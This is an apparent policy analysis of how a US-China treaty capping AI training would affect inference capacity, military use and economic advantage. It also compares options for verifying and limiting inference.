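Translation takes little computation. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, so a model translating it reads and writes about 24,000 tokens in total. Translating a million hours a day would take 2.4 × 10^10 tokens. For the earlier example of a model with 20 billion weights, that is about 10^21 FLOP a day, which fewer than 60 H100s could supply at a tenth of their 8-bit speed. Transcribing the speech would take some more. Either country can translate everything it intercepts, so a larger fleet would add almost nothing.

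Surveillance can use nearly unlimited amounts of inference. If a large model looked at one frame a second from each of 100 million cameras and used 300 tokens per frame, it would process 3 × 10^10 tokens a second, six times the world total at the end of 2025. Police forces can reduce this to 30 million tokens a second by having a small program in or near each camera pick out one frame in a thousand for the large model. China has strong reasons to work this way because its camera networks are dense and its chips are scarce. The small programs need little training, so a training cap would hardly affect them.

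A larger inference fleet helps with some cyber operations more than others. The AISI tests suggest that either country could give a single important target as many tokens as a model can usefully spend. A larger fleet lets an attacker try more targets at once and a defender check more systems. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the general in charge of defending those networks blames years of neglect for their condition. Extra inference would help his staff find more weaknesses, but they would still need people and money to repair them.

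The same limit applies to combat. If analysis takes three of the twelve hours between spotting a target and striking it, instant analysis saves a quarter of the time. An army with 300 missiles gains little from a system that finds 3,000 targets instead of 1,000, although it may choose better ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews journal articles in which Chinese specialists complain of weaknesses in the PLA's data, sensors, communications and testing, none of which more chips would fix.

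### If the models stopped improving

Armed forces tend to run older models than the public does, because each new one must pass security tests and go through purchasing. If a cap stopped better models from being trained, the US and Chinese militaries could be running the best models available to them within a year or two, and would gain more from learning to use them.

The two militaries could also adapt the models to their own work. A training run below MIRI's approval threshold could cover 17 billion tokens, enough for a very large library of manuals, reports and past orders. Neither military would show secret training data to the other country's inspectors, so the approval threshold would probably limit secret training in practice.

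A freeze would preserve the American lead in closed models, but the US government could use that lead only on terms that its suppliers accept or that it can force on them. The PLA's models may be weaker, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model that the PLA runs on its own servers. The PLA can also use foreign open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama. The quality gap would matter most for difficult work such as planning and cyber operations, and least for translation or sorting documents.

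With the models fixed, the balance could still shift if one side learned to use them better. American forces have a head start from using AI in a large war, while the PLA has not fought one since 1979. Exercises can partly close that gap, and a long freeze would allow many of them. The PLA might also learn from American experience, though the most useful lessons are secret.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening, partly because secret chip fleets are hard to count. Five hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each drawing no more power than many ordinary factories, would add just over 1% to China's stock of 4 million but would enlarge a military reserve of 100,000 by half. Estimates of state capacity are therefore much less certain than estimates of national capacity. Heavy use would also compete with civilian needs. If China's roughly 2 million active troops used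 as many tokens per person as Meta's employees, they would need about 47 trillion a day, a third of China's reported daily use in March 2026.

### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the Shenzhen agreement on military AI in two different ways on CNBC on 20 November 2026. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign.

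China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control of AI but does not mention an agreement on military use. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower but clearer commitment in 2024, when they agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

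Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A person might be involved by approving each strike, by watching with the power to stop it, or by ordering a mission and leaving the rest to a machine. He named no way to check compliance, and a human's approval leaves little trace that a rival could inspect. American rules already call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so Washington could claim to comply without changing anything. NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite of those rules by early September. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the rewrite could radically change the American approach.

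The definitions would affect how useful a larger fleet of chips is in war. Suppose AI proposes 600 targets a day. One officer spending 45 seconds on each could approve them all in seven and a half hours. If the rule required ten minutes of review per target, the same list would take 100 hours of officers' time, and a military with too few trained reviewers would gain nothing from using more chips to produce a longer list. Under the loosest reading, in which a commander approves the operation once, the number of targets could grow with the fleet until the weapons ran out.

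## Working out who gains under a training-only cap

An army with too few officers to review the targets that AI proposes gains nothing from more chips, and a whole economy has a limit of the same kind. The AI work done in a country is the smaller of two amounts: what its chips can run, and what its people and firms are ready to hand over. As a formula:

work done = the smaller of (capacity) and (potential workload × adoption)

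Capacity is the amount of work a country's inference fleet can complete in a given period. Potential workload is all the work the available models could usefully do in that country, and adoption is the share of it that users are ready to hand over. If the potential workload is 100 units and adoption is 30%, users offer 30 units. A fleet with a capacity of 50 can do all 30 with 20 to spare, while a fleet with a capacity of 20 leaves 10 waiting.

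### Three cases

All the numbers in these cases are illustrative. The first case uses the fleets from the invented example in the chip count, after a cap has freed most research chips. The United States has a capacity of 88 and China 13.5. Each country has a potential workload of 100. Adoption is 26% in the United States and 15% in China, close to Microsoft's 2025 estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI.

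American users request 26 units of work. The American fleet does all of it and leaves 62 units of capacity idle, so the United States is adoption-bound. Chinese users request 15 units but the Chinese fleet can run only 13.5, so China is slightly capacity-bound. The United States has 6.5 times China's capacity but does 1.9 times as much work.

In the second case, better chips and serving software let each country's fleet run ten times as many tasks. Capacity rises to 880 units in the United States and 135 in China, far more than either country uses. If adoption has reached 40% in the United States and 60% in China, the United States runs 40 units and China runs 60.

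In the third case, cheaper tasks lead people to find ten times as much work for AI, so the potential workload is 1,000 units in each country. American users submit 400 units, and the American fleet completes them all. Chinese users submit 600, but the Chinese fleet can still complete only 135.

| Case | US capacity | US work offered | US work done | Chinese capacity | Chinese work offered | Chinese work done |
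|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88 | 26 | 26 | 13.5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Two | 880 | 40 | 40 | 135 | 60 | 60 |
| Three | 880 | 400 | 400 | 135 | 600 | 135 |

China needs both cheap tasks and higher adoption to take the lead in the second case. The United States would lead by 26 to 15 with cheap tasks but the old adoption rates, and by 40 to 13.5 with the new adoption rates but the old costs.

The United States is limited by adoption in all three cases, so extra American chips add nothing. Each extra point of American adoption adds one unit of work in the first two cases and ten in the third. In China, extra chips add a little work in the first case, none in the second and a great deal in the third.

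### How much more work cheaper tasks bring

China leads in the second case and trails in the third because the workload grows by different amounts when tasks become cheaper. If the workload doesn't grow, China leads by 60 to 40. At 2.25 times the old workload, Chinese users submit 135 units of work, which fills their fleet. At 3.4 times, American users also submit 135 units, so the countries are level. At 22 times, the American fleet is also full, and the United States does 6.5 times as much work as China.

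Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of *e*, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the work users want done by 10^*e*. The two countries tie when 10^*e* is 3.4, so *e* is about 0.53. China leads at lower elasticities and the United States at higher ones. If the American fleet is 9 times as large as China's (the central estimate) rather than 6.5 times, Chinese capacity in the last two cases is 98 and the tie comes at an elasticity of 0.39.

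Epoch AI's published growth rates allow a rough check. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in 2026, while the price of a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. If falling prices caused all the growth in demand, the elasticity would be 0.59 at the median rate of price decline, 1.05 at the slowest and 0.34 at the fastest. The tie lies inside that range. The true figure for recent years is probably higher, because many users moved to newer, more expensive models and did not get the full fall in price. But some of the growth came from new abilities, which would arrive much more slowly under a cap.

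The chip market also offers evidence that American chips have not sat idle as tasks have become cheaper. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Developers were limiting customers' use, raising prices or cutting research to cope with the shortage. The head of TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027.

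That shortage is hard to reconcile with the first case, where more than two thirds of the American fleet stands idle. In the invented example, the United States ran 40 units of inference before the cap, so a shortage then would mean that users wanted more than 40 units, not 26. But a shortage before a cap is compatible with idle chips after it. If American users wanted 60 units, a fleet of 40 would fall short, and a fleet enlarged to 88 by the cap would have 28 to spare. American users would fill that spare capacity in two months if demand grew tenfold a year, or in two years if it grew 20% a year.

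### Changes that would reverse the result

The second and third cases are the useful ones to vary because they have opposite winners. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

| Change | Second case (China 60, US 40) | Third case (US 400, China 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models can do only two thirds of the work | Level at 40 | No change |
| China uses five to eight times the computation per task to match American quality | US leads, 40 to 17–27 | US leads, 400 to 17–27 |
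| Both countries run the same open-weight models | No change | No change |
| Adoption reaches 100% in both | Level at 100 | US leads, 880 to 135 |
| China imports 3 million H200s | No change | US leads, 400 to 236 |
| China's fleet triples | No change | About level, 405 to 400 |
| China's fleet grows to four sevenths of the American one | No change | China leads, 503 to 400 |

China could lose its lead in the second case if its models are weaker. If the best Chinese model could do only two thirds of the work that the American one can, Chinese users would have 40 units of work for it instead of 60. They could have the weaker model think longer to match the American one, but at the earlier estimate of five to eight times as much computation per task, the Chinese fleet could do only 17 to 27 units of work. In practice, firms would save long thinking for the tasks that need it, and China would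 end up between the two results.

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates the American lead over China at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, as American companies and officials crack down on distillation and chip exports. A nine-month lag may matter little in translation or customer service, which older models already do well, but a great deal in programming. It is hard to say whether it would reduce the total amount of useful work by a third.

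An agreement could also be designed to close the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sketches a deal in which China checks that American developers are moving slowly and perhaps receives the previous generation of American models in return.

Open-weight models have a similar effect. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that an American company that publishes a model better than anything China has moves the contest from invention to diffusion, where China may be stronger. In the second case he would be right, because sharing the best model secures China's lead. In the third case publishing the model changes nothing, because China already has more work than its chips can do.

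Chinese open-weight models also add to American AI adoption. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. Their contribution to American adoption may not last, since Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic.

A longer cap would shrink China's lead in the second case. If each country closes 15% of its remaining distance to full adoption every year, the gap of 20 units halves in a little over four years and eventually disappears. In the third case, a longer cap helps the United States, which has idle chips for new users while China has none. At full adoption both countries use all their chips, so the ratio of work done equals the ratio of chips.

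The cap might not last that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which each country can secretly restart development. In the main example, China's developers start six months behind and get 81% of their initial progress from American ideas. Once the Americans halt, China has fewer new ideas to borrow as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. But the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret restart goes faster the later it begins. After two years, catching up takes only 5.7 months. Each government then has less time to discover a violation and respond, and the monitoring needed to deter one becomes more expensive. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if it costs half as much.

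Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast how long a real cap would last. A treaty that limited chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, would lengthen his timelines. He also finds that a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the chip growth that would help China most in the third case would also make the agreement harder to keep.

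To catch up in that case, China needs about three times its current capacity. The size of the American fleet hardly matters as long as it has chips to spare. Chinese officials reported that the country's AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026. At that pace it would triple in about 13 months, but China would catch up by then only if users' demand did not grow. If demand doubled, American users would want 800 units of work done, and China would need six times its current capacity to match that.

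China is also unlikely to keep up that pace. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Money is also a constraint. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Smuggling has been larger than earlier counts suggested, but still too small to sustain that pace. Nanos, Patel and Sherman report in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts with its surrounding equipment, so this is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 through 2025. The difference would increase a stock of 4 million by about a tenth, or somewhat more if the smuggled chips are newer models.

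An agreement itself could bring far more growth. Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the United States and China pause the frontier at the level of top human experts while chip production continues. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that Plan A's designers expect the American share of the world's computing power to fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. With the 2040 shares, if American capacity were 880, Chinese capacity would be 503, enough to reverse the third case. Under Plan A, the world's total computing power would also grow about ten-thousandfold in ten years. Users might not find enough work for so many chips, and then adoption would decide who gains, as in the second case.

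Counting units of work overstates the American lead in the third case, because a country short of chips will use them for its most valuable tasks first. Suppose users in both countries rank their tasks by value, and the value of each further unit halves every 70 units. China's 135 units are then worth about three quarters as much as the American 400. If value instead falls more slowly, in a straight line to zero at the thousandth unit, the American lead in value is about 2.5 to one. To get this much value from its chips, China would need prices or officials to direct them to the best uses, and officials with adoption targets may prefer to spread them widely.

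### Published views on compute and diffusion

Most arguments about chips and adoption concern open competition, in which both countries keep training models. Lennart Heim makes the strongest case for total computing power in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, whose text appeared both as a 2025 RAND commentary and on ChinaTalk. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but cannot supply the whole market. He describes running copies of a model as virtual employees and expects the United States, with about ten times China's computing power, to have proportionally more of them.

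The best reply to Heim is the first case, in which American users have too little work ready for the virtual employees. A tenfold lead in chips produces a tenfold lead in work only if both countries' chips are fully used. Heim partly concedes this when he calls the American advantage a capacity to deploy "and integrate" AI, since integration depends on firms. His defenders can point to the chip shortage that CNAS documents, because ready work is not the limit while American customers are queuing for tokens. But the queue formed while models were improving and research was using much of the fleet. A cap, which Heim does not discuss, would change both conditions.

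Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 does not discuss a training-only cap. It divides the competition between the United States and China into intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first and describes computing power as essential to all four. But Anthropic concedes that China could more than make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, and this happens in one of the paper's two scenarios.

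Its scenario only partly resembles the second case. China adopts quickly there, but it also buys chips under licence, smuggles them and rents them abroad. If American officials closed those routes, as Anthropic wants, the third case would be a better guide. The best reply is that a low cap would freeze the lead in intelligence, which Anthropic ranks as the most important front, so any new advantage would have to come from adoption, where the company admits China could win.

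Some analysts expect China to come out ahead because of how widely it uses AI, and they start from what each government is betting on. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that the best models bring lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that scale of use and AI in physical machines will matter more. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is running toward "the wrong finish line". A cap would strengthen these analysts' argument by undermining the American bet, which depends on better models continuing to arrive.

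The best reply is that China needs chips to use AI deeply as well as widely. Somala's 2025 answer was that even with one-fifteenth of the hardware, China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States if its models were 30 times as efficient. He based the efficiency figure on his estimate that DeepSeek's R1 was about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. But that is also the ratio of the two companies' list prices at the time, $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, which include profit. A thirtyfold advantage would also be very unlikely to last, because American companies can usually copy Chinese methods quickly.

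Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because it has the electricity, the researchers and a coordinated effort to use AI across the economy. He thought it lacked only computing power, and expected it to have almost every other advantage if it ever got enough of it. This is close to the argument of the second case. He now doubts that China will get enough, because the gap in chips keeps widening and Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips. He also worries that the Communist Party intimidates the entrepreneurs who would develop new uses for AI.

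In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates three levels of competition: compute, models and applications. He puts the United States ahead in compute by about ten to one, which he equates to a lead of one or two years, and expects China to be strongest in applications. He says Chinese planners accept slightly weaker models and hope to win by building them into robots, drones, factories and weapons, while American models answer questions in data centres. In a footnote, he limits this prediction mainly to hardware because he thinks the United States has the better software industry.

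The third case is the obvious objection to his argument, because AI in schools and offices would run into the limits of China's fleet. His footnote partly answers it, because much factory AI can run on cheap chips outside the national fleet. If 265 of the 600 units of work that Chinese users have in the third case ran on such chips, China would match the American 400. That assumes American users have no work that could be moved in the same way, and a robot that needs a large model to plan its movements would still depend on a data centre.

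Alexander also points out that some American rules fall on users. He cites Colorado's 2024 AI law, under which schools, hospitals and employers that let AI make decisions would have to assess its effects every year and notify the people affected. Such a law would lower American adoption, which is the binding limit in all three cases. But protection against bad decisions may also increase trust in AI, which is low in the United States.

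In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary think it is unclear whether China has a diffusion advantage, partly because surveys conflict and the United States leads in cloud computing. They add that some of the American success in spreading AI comes from American firms using Chinese models. If they are right, the 60% and 40% in the second case are unsupported. With equal adoption, the two countries would tie in that case, and the United States would lead by at least as much as before in the third.

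Their doubts apply equally to claims of an American advantage. Surveys that disagree don't show that the countries are level. CSIS is most useful as a warning against putting any confident adoption figure into the rule. Like Wang and JPMorganChase, CSIS does not consider a limit on training.

### Writers who do consider a limit

The nearest published answer is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research group Forethought. Parrack argues that the United States can slow the development of frontier models without giving up its real advantage over China, which is a ninefold lead in computing power rather than a research lead of a few months. He expects that as AI improves, a country with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers and more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces.

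Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China pools its chips and the United States can't, export controls break down, or the United States loses its lead by accident. Pooling would do little for deployment in the third case. If a fifth of China's chips stand idle and pooling brings them all into use, capacity rises by a quarter, from 135 to 169. A breakdown of export controls is more serious because it could give China the tripling it needs. The argument could also fail because American firms might not have enough work ready for all those AI workers, which is the subject of the first two cases.

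IFP proposes limits that would apply only if companies automated AI research and this created severe risks. The limits would give companies an incentive to move chips and staff from that research into inference and new applications, so that existing abilities spread faster. If a shortage of computing capacity were holding back AI use in the United States, the freed chips would help immediately. If slow adoption were holding it back, the chips would sit idle, and the engineers who moved to building applications would help more.

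Other writers ask whether a limit is safe or acceptable, and say less about who would gain from deployment. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that is based on MIRI's thresholds and allows the same freedom for inference on existing models. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* makes an American slowdown conditional on China showing restraint in return.

Alexander's first essay mentioned a mutual pause only in passing. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing Plan A*, he endorses a ceiling on AI ability that both governments would raise together, with the resulting models available to everyone. He thinks China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. He also notes that the race could shift to deployment. If the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would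 rise about ninefold in ten years. Those rates are far beyond anything in economic history, but even at ordinary rates, a country that grew two percentage points faster than its rival would gain about a fifth on it over ten years.

Each government could make calculations like these before signing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by letting its companies catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. In the third case, a treaty that froze both fleets would leave China with 135 units to America's 400, while one that gave China its eventual share of chips under Plan A would put it ahead by 503 to 400. If the second case describes the future better, China could accept a freeze on chips and still lead.

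## What an agreement could do about inference

A treaty that caps training could also cover inference. It could slow down individual AI systems, limit each country's chips, require the country with more chips to share them, or forbid certain uses. These terms would shift the balance between the United States and China in different directions, and inspectors would have to check different things for each.

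### Leaving inference free

The simplest choice, and the one in the MIRI draft, is to let existing models keep running. Hospitals and firms keep the models they already use, so governments have less to explain to voters and companies, and the treaty is easier to sign. Inspectors only need to confirm that large groups of chips are running models, not training them. Which country gains then depends mainly on whether users want more inference than China's chips can provide.

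Scher and colleagues accept a serious risk in exchange for those benefits. If a country walked out of the agreement, its chips would be ready for training at once. At the speed they assume, a million connected H100s would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days, and both countries own more than a million. If slow cables connected the chips, the country would also need time to rewire them. Scher and colleagues argue that close inspection and governments willing to enforce the rules would deter anyone from trying. They also see early signs, such as inference scaling, that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They think the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but are less sure about a later start.

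### Limiting the speed of a single AI system

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping both the training and the running of AI models. He would limit all the computation behind any output of a model to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's training limit, and the speed of a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. An international agency could later lower or raise both limits. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent a runaway in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

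The accounting starts from a single output, such as an answer, and traces back through every computation whose result could have changed that output. This includes producing the answer, training the model and preparing its training data. If another AI model generated some of the data, that model's training counts too. The tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. To get the speed, an inspector divides the computation that went into the next output by the time between the two outputs.

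This method closes two of the gaps in the MIRI draft. If a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on the answers of one that took 5 × 10^26, the small model counts as slightly more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to produce synthetic data also counts toward the model trained on it. But if a developer trains several models and a person throws out all but one, the discarded models do not count.

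A system running at the maximum speed uses 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. If its model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the system then reaches the overall limit and must stop until a person gives it substantially new input. An agent left to work alone for months would therefore reach the overall limit even if it never exceeded the speed limit.

Most users would never notice the speed limit at the level Aguirre suggests, 10^20 FLOP per second. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, equates this with about 100,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could run as one system, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have to split into about a dozen. With a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the limit allows each system up to 500 million tokens a second, a tenth of what the world produced at the end of 2025. Chips generating text run well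 below their rated speed, but even at a fifth of it, one system could keep two million agents busy at 50 tokens a second each.

The limit would barely affect the national comparison either. America's 37 million H100-equivalents could run 370 systems at the maximum speed and China's 4 million could run 40, so the ratio would stay at about nine to one. The United States would lose only the ability to put several hundred thousand chips on one problem, which would help China a little in the very largest projects.

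Whether many small systems could escape the limit depends on whether they exchange results. Suppose a company runs a thousand groups of agents, each on 1,000 H100s, for a total of ten times the limit:

- If the groups serve separate customers, nothing one group computes affects another's answers. Each group counts as its own system, at 1% of the limit.
- If they all work on one research problem and read each other's results, every answer depends on all thousand groups, and the company is in breach.
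- If a person reads the thousand reports each evening and writes new instructions, the tracing stops at that person, and the arrangement is legal again.

Aguirre does not say how large a "significant" change has to be. A manager's light edits to an AI-written summary might be enough to allow ten times the permitted computation on one problem. Inspectors could also err in the other direction, because they are supposed to assume that computations are connected unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. Agents from many companies read web pages that other agents wrote, so a strict inspector could treat much of a country's fleet of agents as one system.

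Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce much of this. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may connect to. A remote "governor" could license a set amount of computation at a time, and a chip would stop when its licence ran out. The lists would make it hard to build one enormous cluster for a large training run, which needs very fast links between chips. They would do little to stop a thousand clusters from cooperating by exchanging text, since an agent writing 50 tokens a second sends only about 200 bytes a second. To detect that, inspectors would have to monitor the content of the messages the systems send each other, which is far more intrusive than measuring power use.

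The two countries would also have to agree on who the governor is. By default it would be the company that sold the chip, so Nvidia could switch off data centres in China. Aguirre's alternative is to require signatures from several governors, and Beijing would presumably insist on that.

Both limits would become outdated as methods and chips improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given score in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that pace, a system at the limit five years after signing would match one at almost 100 times the limit at signing. As chips get faster, the rules would also cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually single chips.

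### Limiting total chips

Negotiators could instead limit how many chips each country has. Inspectors would then count chips without needing to know what each one was doing. Breaking out of the agreement would also take much longer. Scher and colleagues think it might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They decided against this because they wanted to keep existing models in use, and a chip limit would restrict a hospital's use of a model as well as forbidden training.

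A chip limit restricts the larger fleet most in absolute terms, but the country with that fleet does not necessarily lose the most work. The table applies four rules to the third case in the previous section, in which American users want 400 units of work and Chinese users want 600.

| Rule | US capacity | Chinese capacity | Work done, US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 880 | 135 | 400 to 135 |
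| Each country gives up half its chips | 440 | 67.5 | 400 to 67.5 |
| Both have a ceiling of 400 | 400 | 135, able to grow to 400 | 400 to 135, then up to 400 each |
| Both have a ceiling of 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 each |

An equal percentage cut removes more than six times as many chips from the United States as from China, but only China loses work, because the American fleet had spare capacity. A common ceiling helps China, and a lower one helps it more. Washington would therefore prefer equal cuts and Beijing a common ceiling, and each could call its own proposal fair. In the second case, where tasks need little compute and users want only 40 and 60 units, none of these rules changes the work done.

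Hidden chips matter more as the legal fleet shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which is about a sixth of a fleet of 4 million but would be a third of a fleet of 2 million. Better serving software would also let each permitted chip do more, so a fixed ceiling would limit inference less each year.

### Restricting particular uses

A treaty could leave most inference alone and forbid only certain uses of it. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate, because it lets a country turn spare chips into better models. Amodei's November proposal for speed limits on self-improvement comes closest to such a rule. He had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

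The United States would give up more than China under a ban that both obeyed, because its larger fleet can run more research agents and experiments. In the earlier invented example, a ban that worked would prevent the ninefold gap that opened over three years. If only one country obeyed, the other would have those three years of progress to itself, a 27-fold gain for the United States but only a threefold gain for China. China therefore has more to fear from an undetected violation.

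To enforce a ban, inspectors must know what the agents are working on. In the United States, Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators could read the agents' records and ask what a project was for. A Chinese team doing this inside Anthropic, or an American one inside DeepSeek, would learn trade secrets. Amodei limits the global part of his plan to whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible.

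Even willing evaluators would find some cases hard to judge. An agent that speeds up a bank's software uses the same skills as one that speeds up a training program, and a company could describe the second job as the first. Small groups of chips are another gap. Under MIRI's rules, anyone may keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At a tenth of their 8-bit speed, and with a model using 100 billion weights per token, those chips could run around 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The agents would have to share the chips with their own experiments, so work on one such group of chips would be slow, but a state could set up thousands of groups.

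Rules on military use, such as the Trump-Xi understanding, would raise the same problem of inspection.

### Trading access

The side with more chips could also offer the other some of its capacity in return for signing. MIRI's draft suggests offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Aguirre would give members technical help in managing their AI systems. Those offers are meant for countries that follow the American and Chinese lead, but China could be offered the same kind of deal.

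In the third case, the American fleet has 480 units of idle capacity, and Chinese users have 465 units of work that their own chips cannot do. If the United States lent 265 units, the two countries would be level at 400. If it lent 465, China would lead by 600 to 400, without any American user giving up anything. In the second case, China has chips to spare and would gain nothing from the offer. Washington would therefore want to set the amount in advance and meter it, while Beijing would want it to grow with demand.

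The United States could provide the inference capacity in monitored data centres outside China. Inspection would be fairly easy, because the operator would control the machines and could keep the chips from training together. But Chinese ministries and many firms would not send sensitive records there, and Washington could end the service overnight. American restrictions of November 2026 on overseas data centres that rent to Chinese firms would make that threat credible.

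The United States could instead sell China chips that are good only for inference. The features that Aguirre describes would provide most of the controls needed, and he says current chips already have the hardware for a first version. A server's eight chips could be built so that they connect only to each other. The chips' licences could expire unless renewed. Inspectors could check where the chips were. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a station sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away.

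MIRI calculates that eight H100s would need four years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP but only about 15 days for one of 10^22, which needs no approval. The restriction would therefore stop large training runs, at least until someone found a good way to train across poorly connected servers. The chips could still be used to generate synthetic data or run research agents, so a government worried about those uses would need to ban them as well.

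Washington has treated inference chips as a risk before. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that the 2025 US restriction on the H20 covered a chip for running trained models. Selling inference-only chips would reverse the reasoning behind that restriction.

### Joining a slowdown to chip controls

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that the United States and other democracies try to coordinate the pace of AI with China. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that such measures would widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

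China's foreign ministry answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Castillo and Chan's Associated Press report, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a Cold War playbook. Stan also says the commerce ministry attacked the essay, but that seems to be a mix-up. The ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), came three days before the essay and dealt with American accusations of distillation. In it, the ministry accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly", which does show how Beijing regards chip policy.

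The experts interviewed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dwelt on Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but their main objection does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation would involve if the United States kept restricting China's access to frontier computing power.

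A training cap would make that question harder to answer. Without a cap, American officials can defend chip controls as a way to keep China from training dangerous models. Once both countries have agreed not to train such models, and inspectors are checking, the controls mostly limit how many copies of permitted models China can run. China would have given up training better models and would still lack the chips to use existing ones as widely as it wants. Anthropic's position that democracies must lead in deploying AI as well as developing it gives Beijing grounds for suspicion. Anthropic has also barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee.

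The best security argument for keeping the controls is that a smaller Chinese fleet would take longer to break out of the treaty. The delay depends on the size of the forbidden run. If all its chips could work together, China would need about three days for a run of 10^27 FLOP with 4 million H100-equivalents, and one day with 12 million. For a run of 10^29 FLOP, it would need about 290 days with the smaller fleet and 96 with the larger one. The controls would therefore delay a run of the size Aguirre would forbid by about two days, and one a hundred times larger by about six months.

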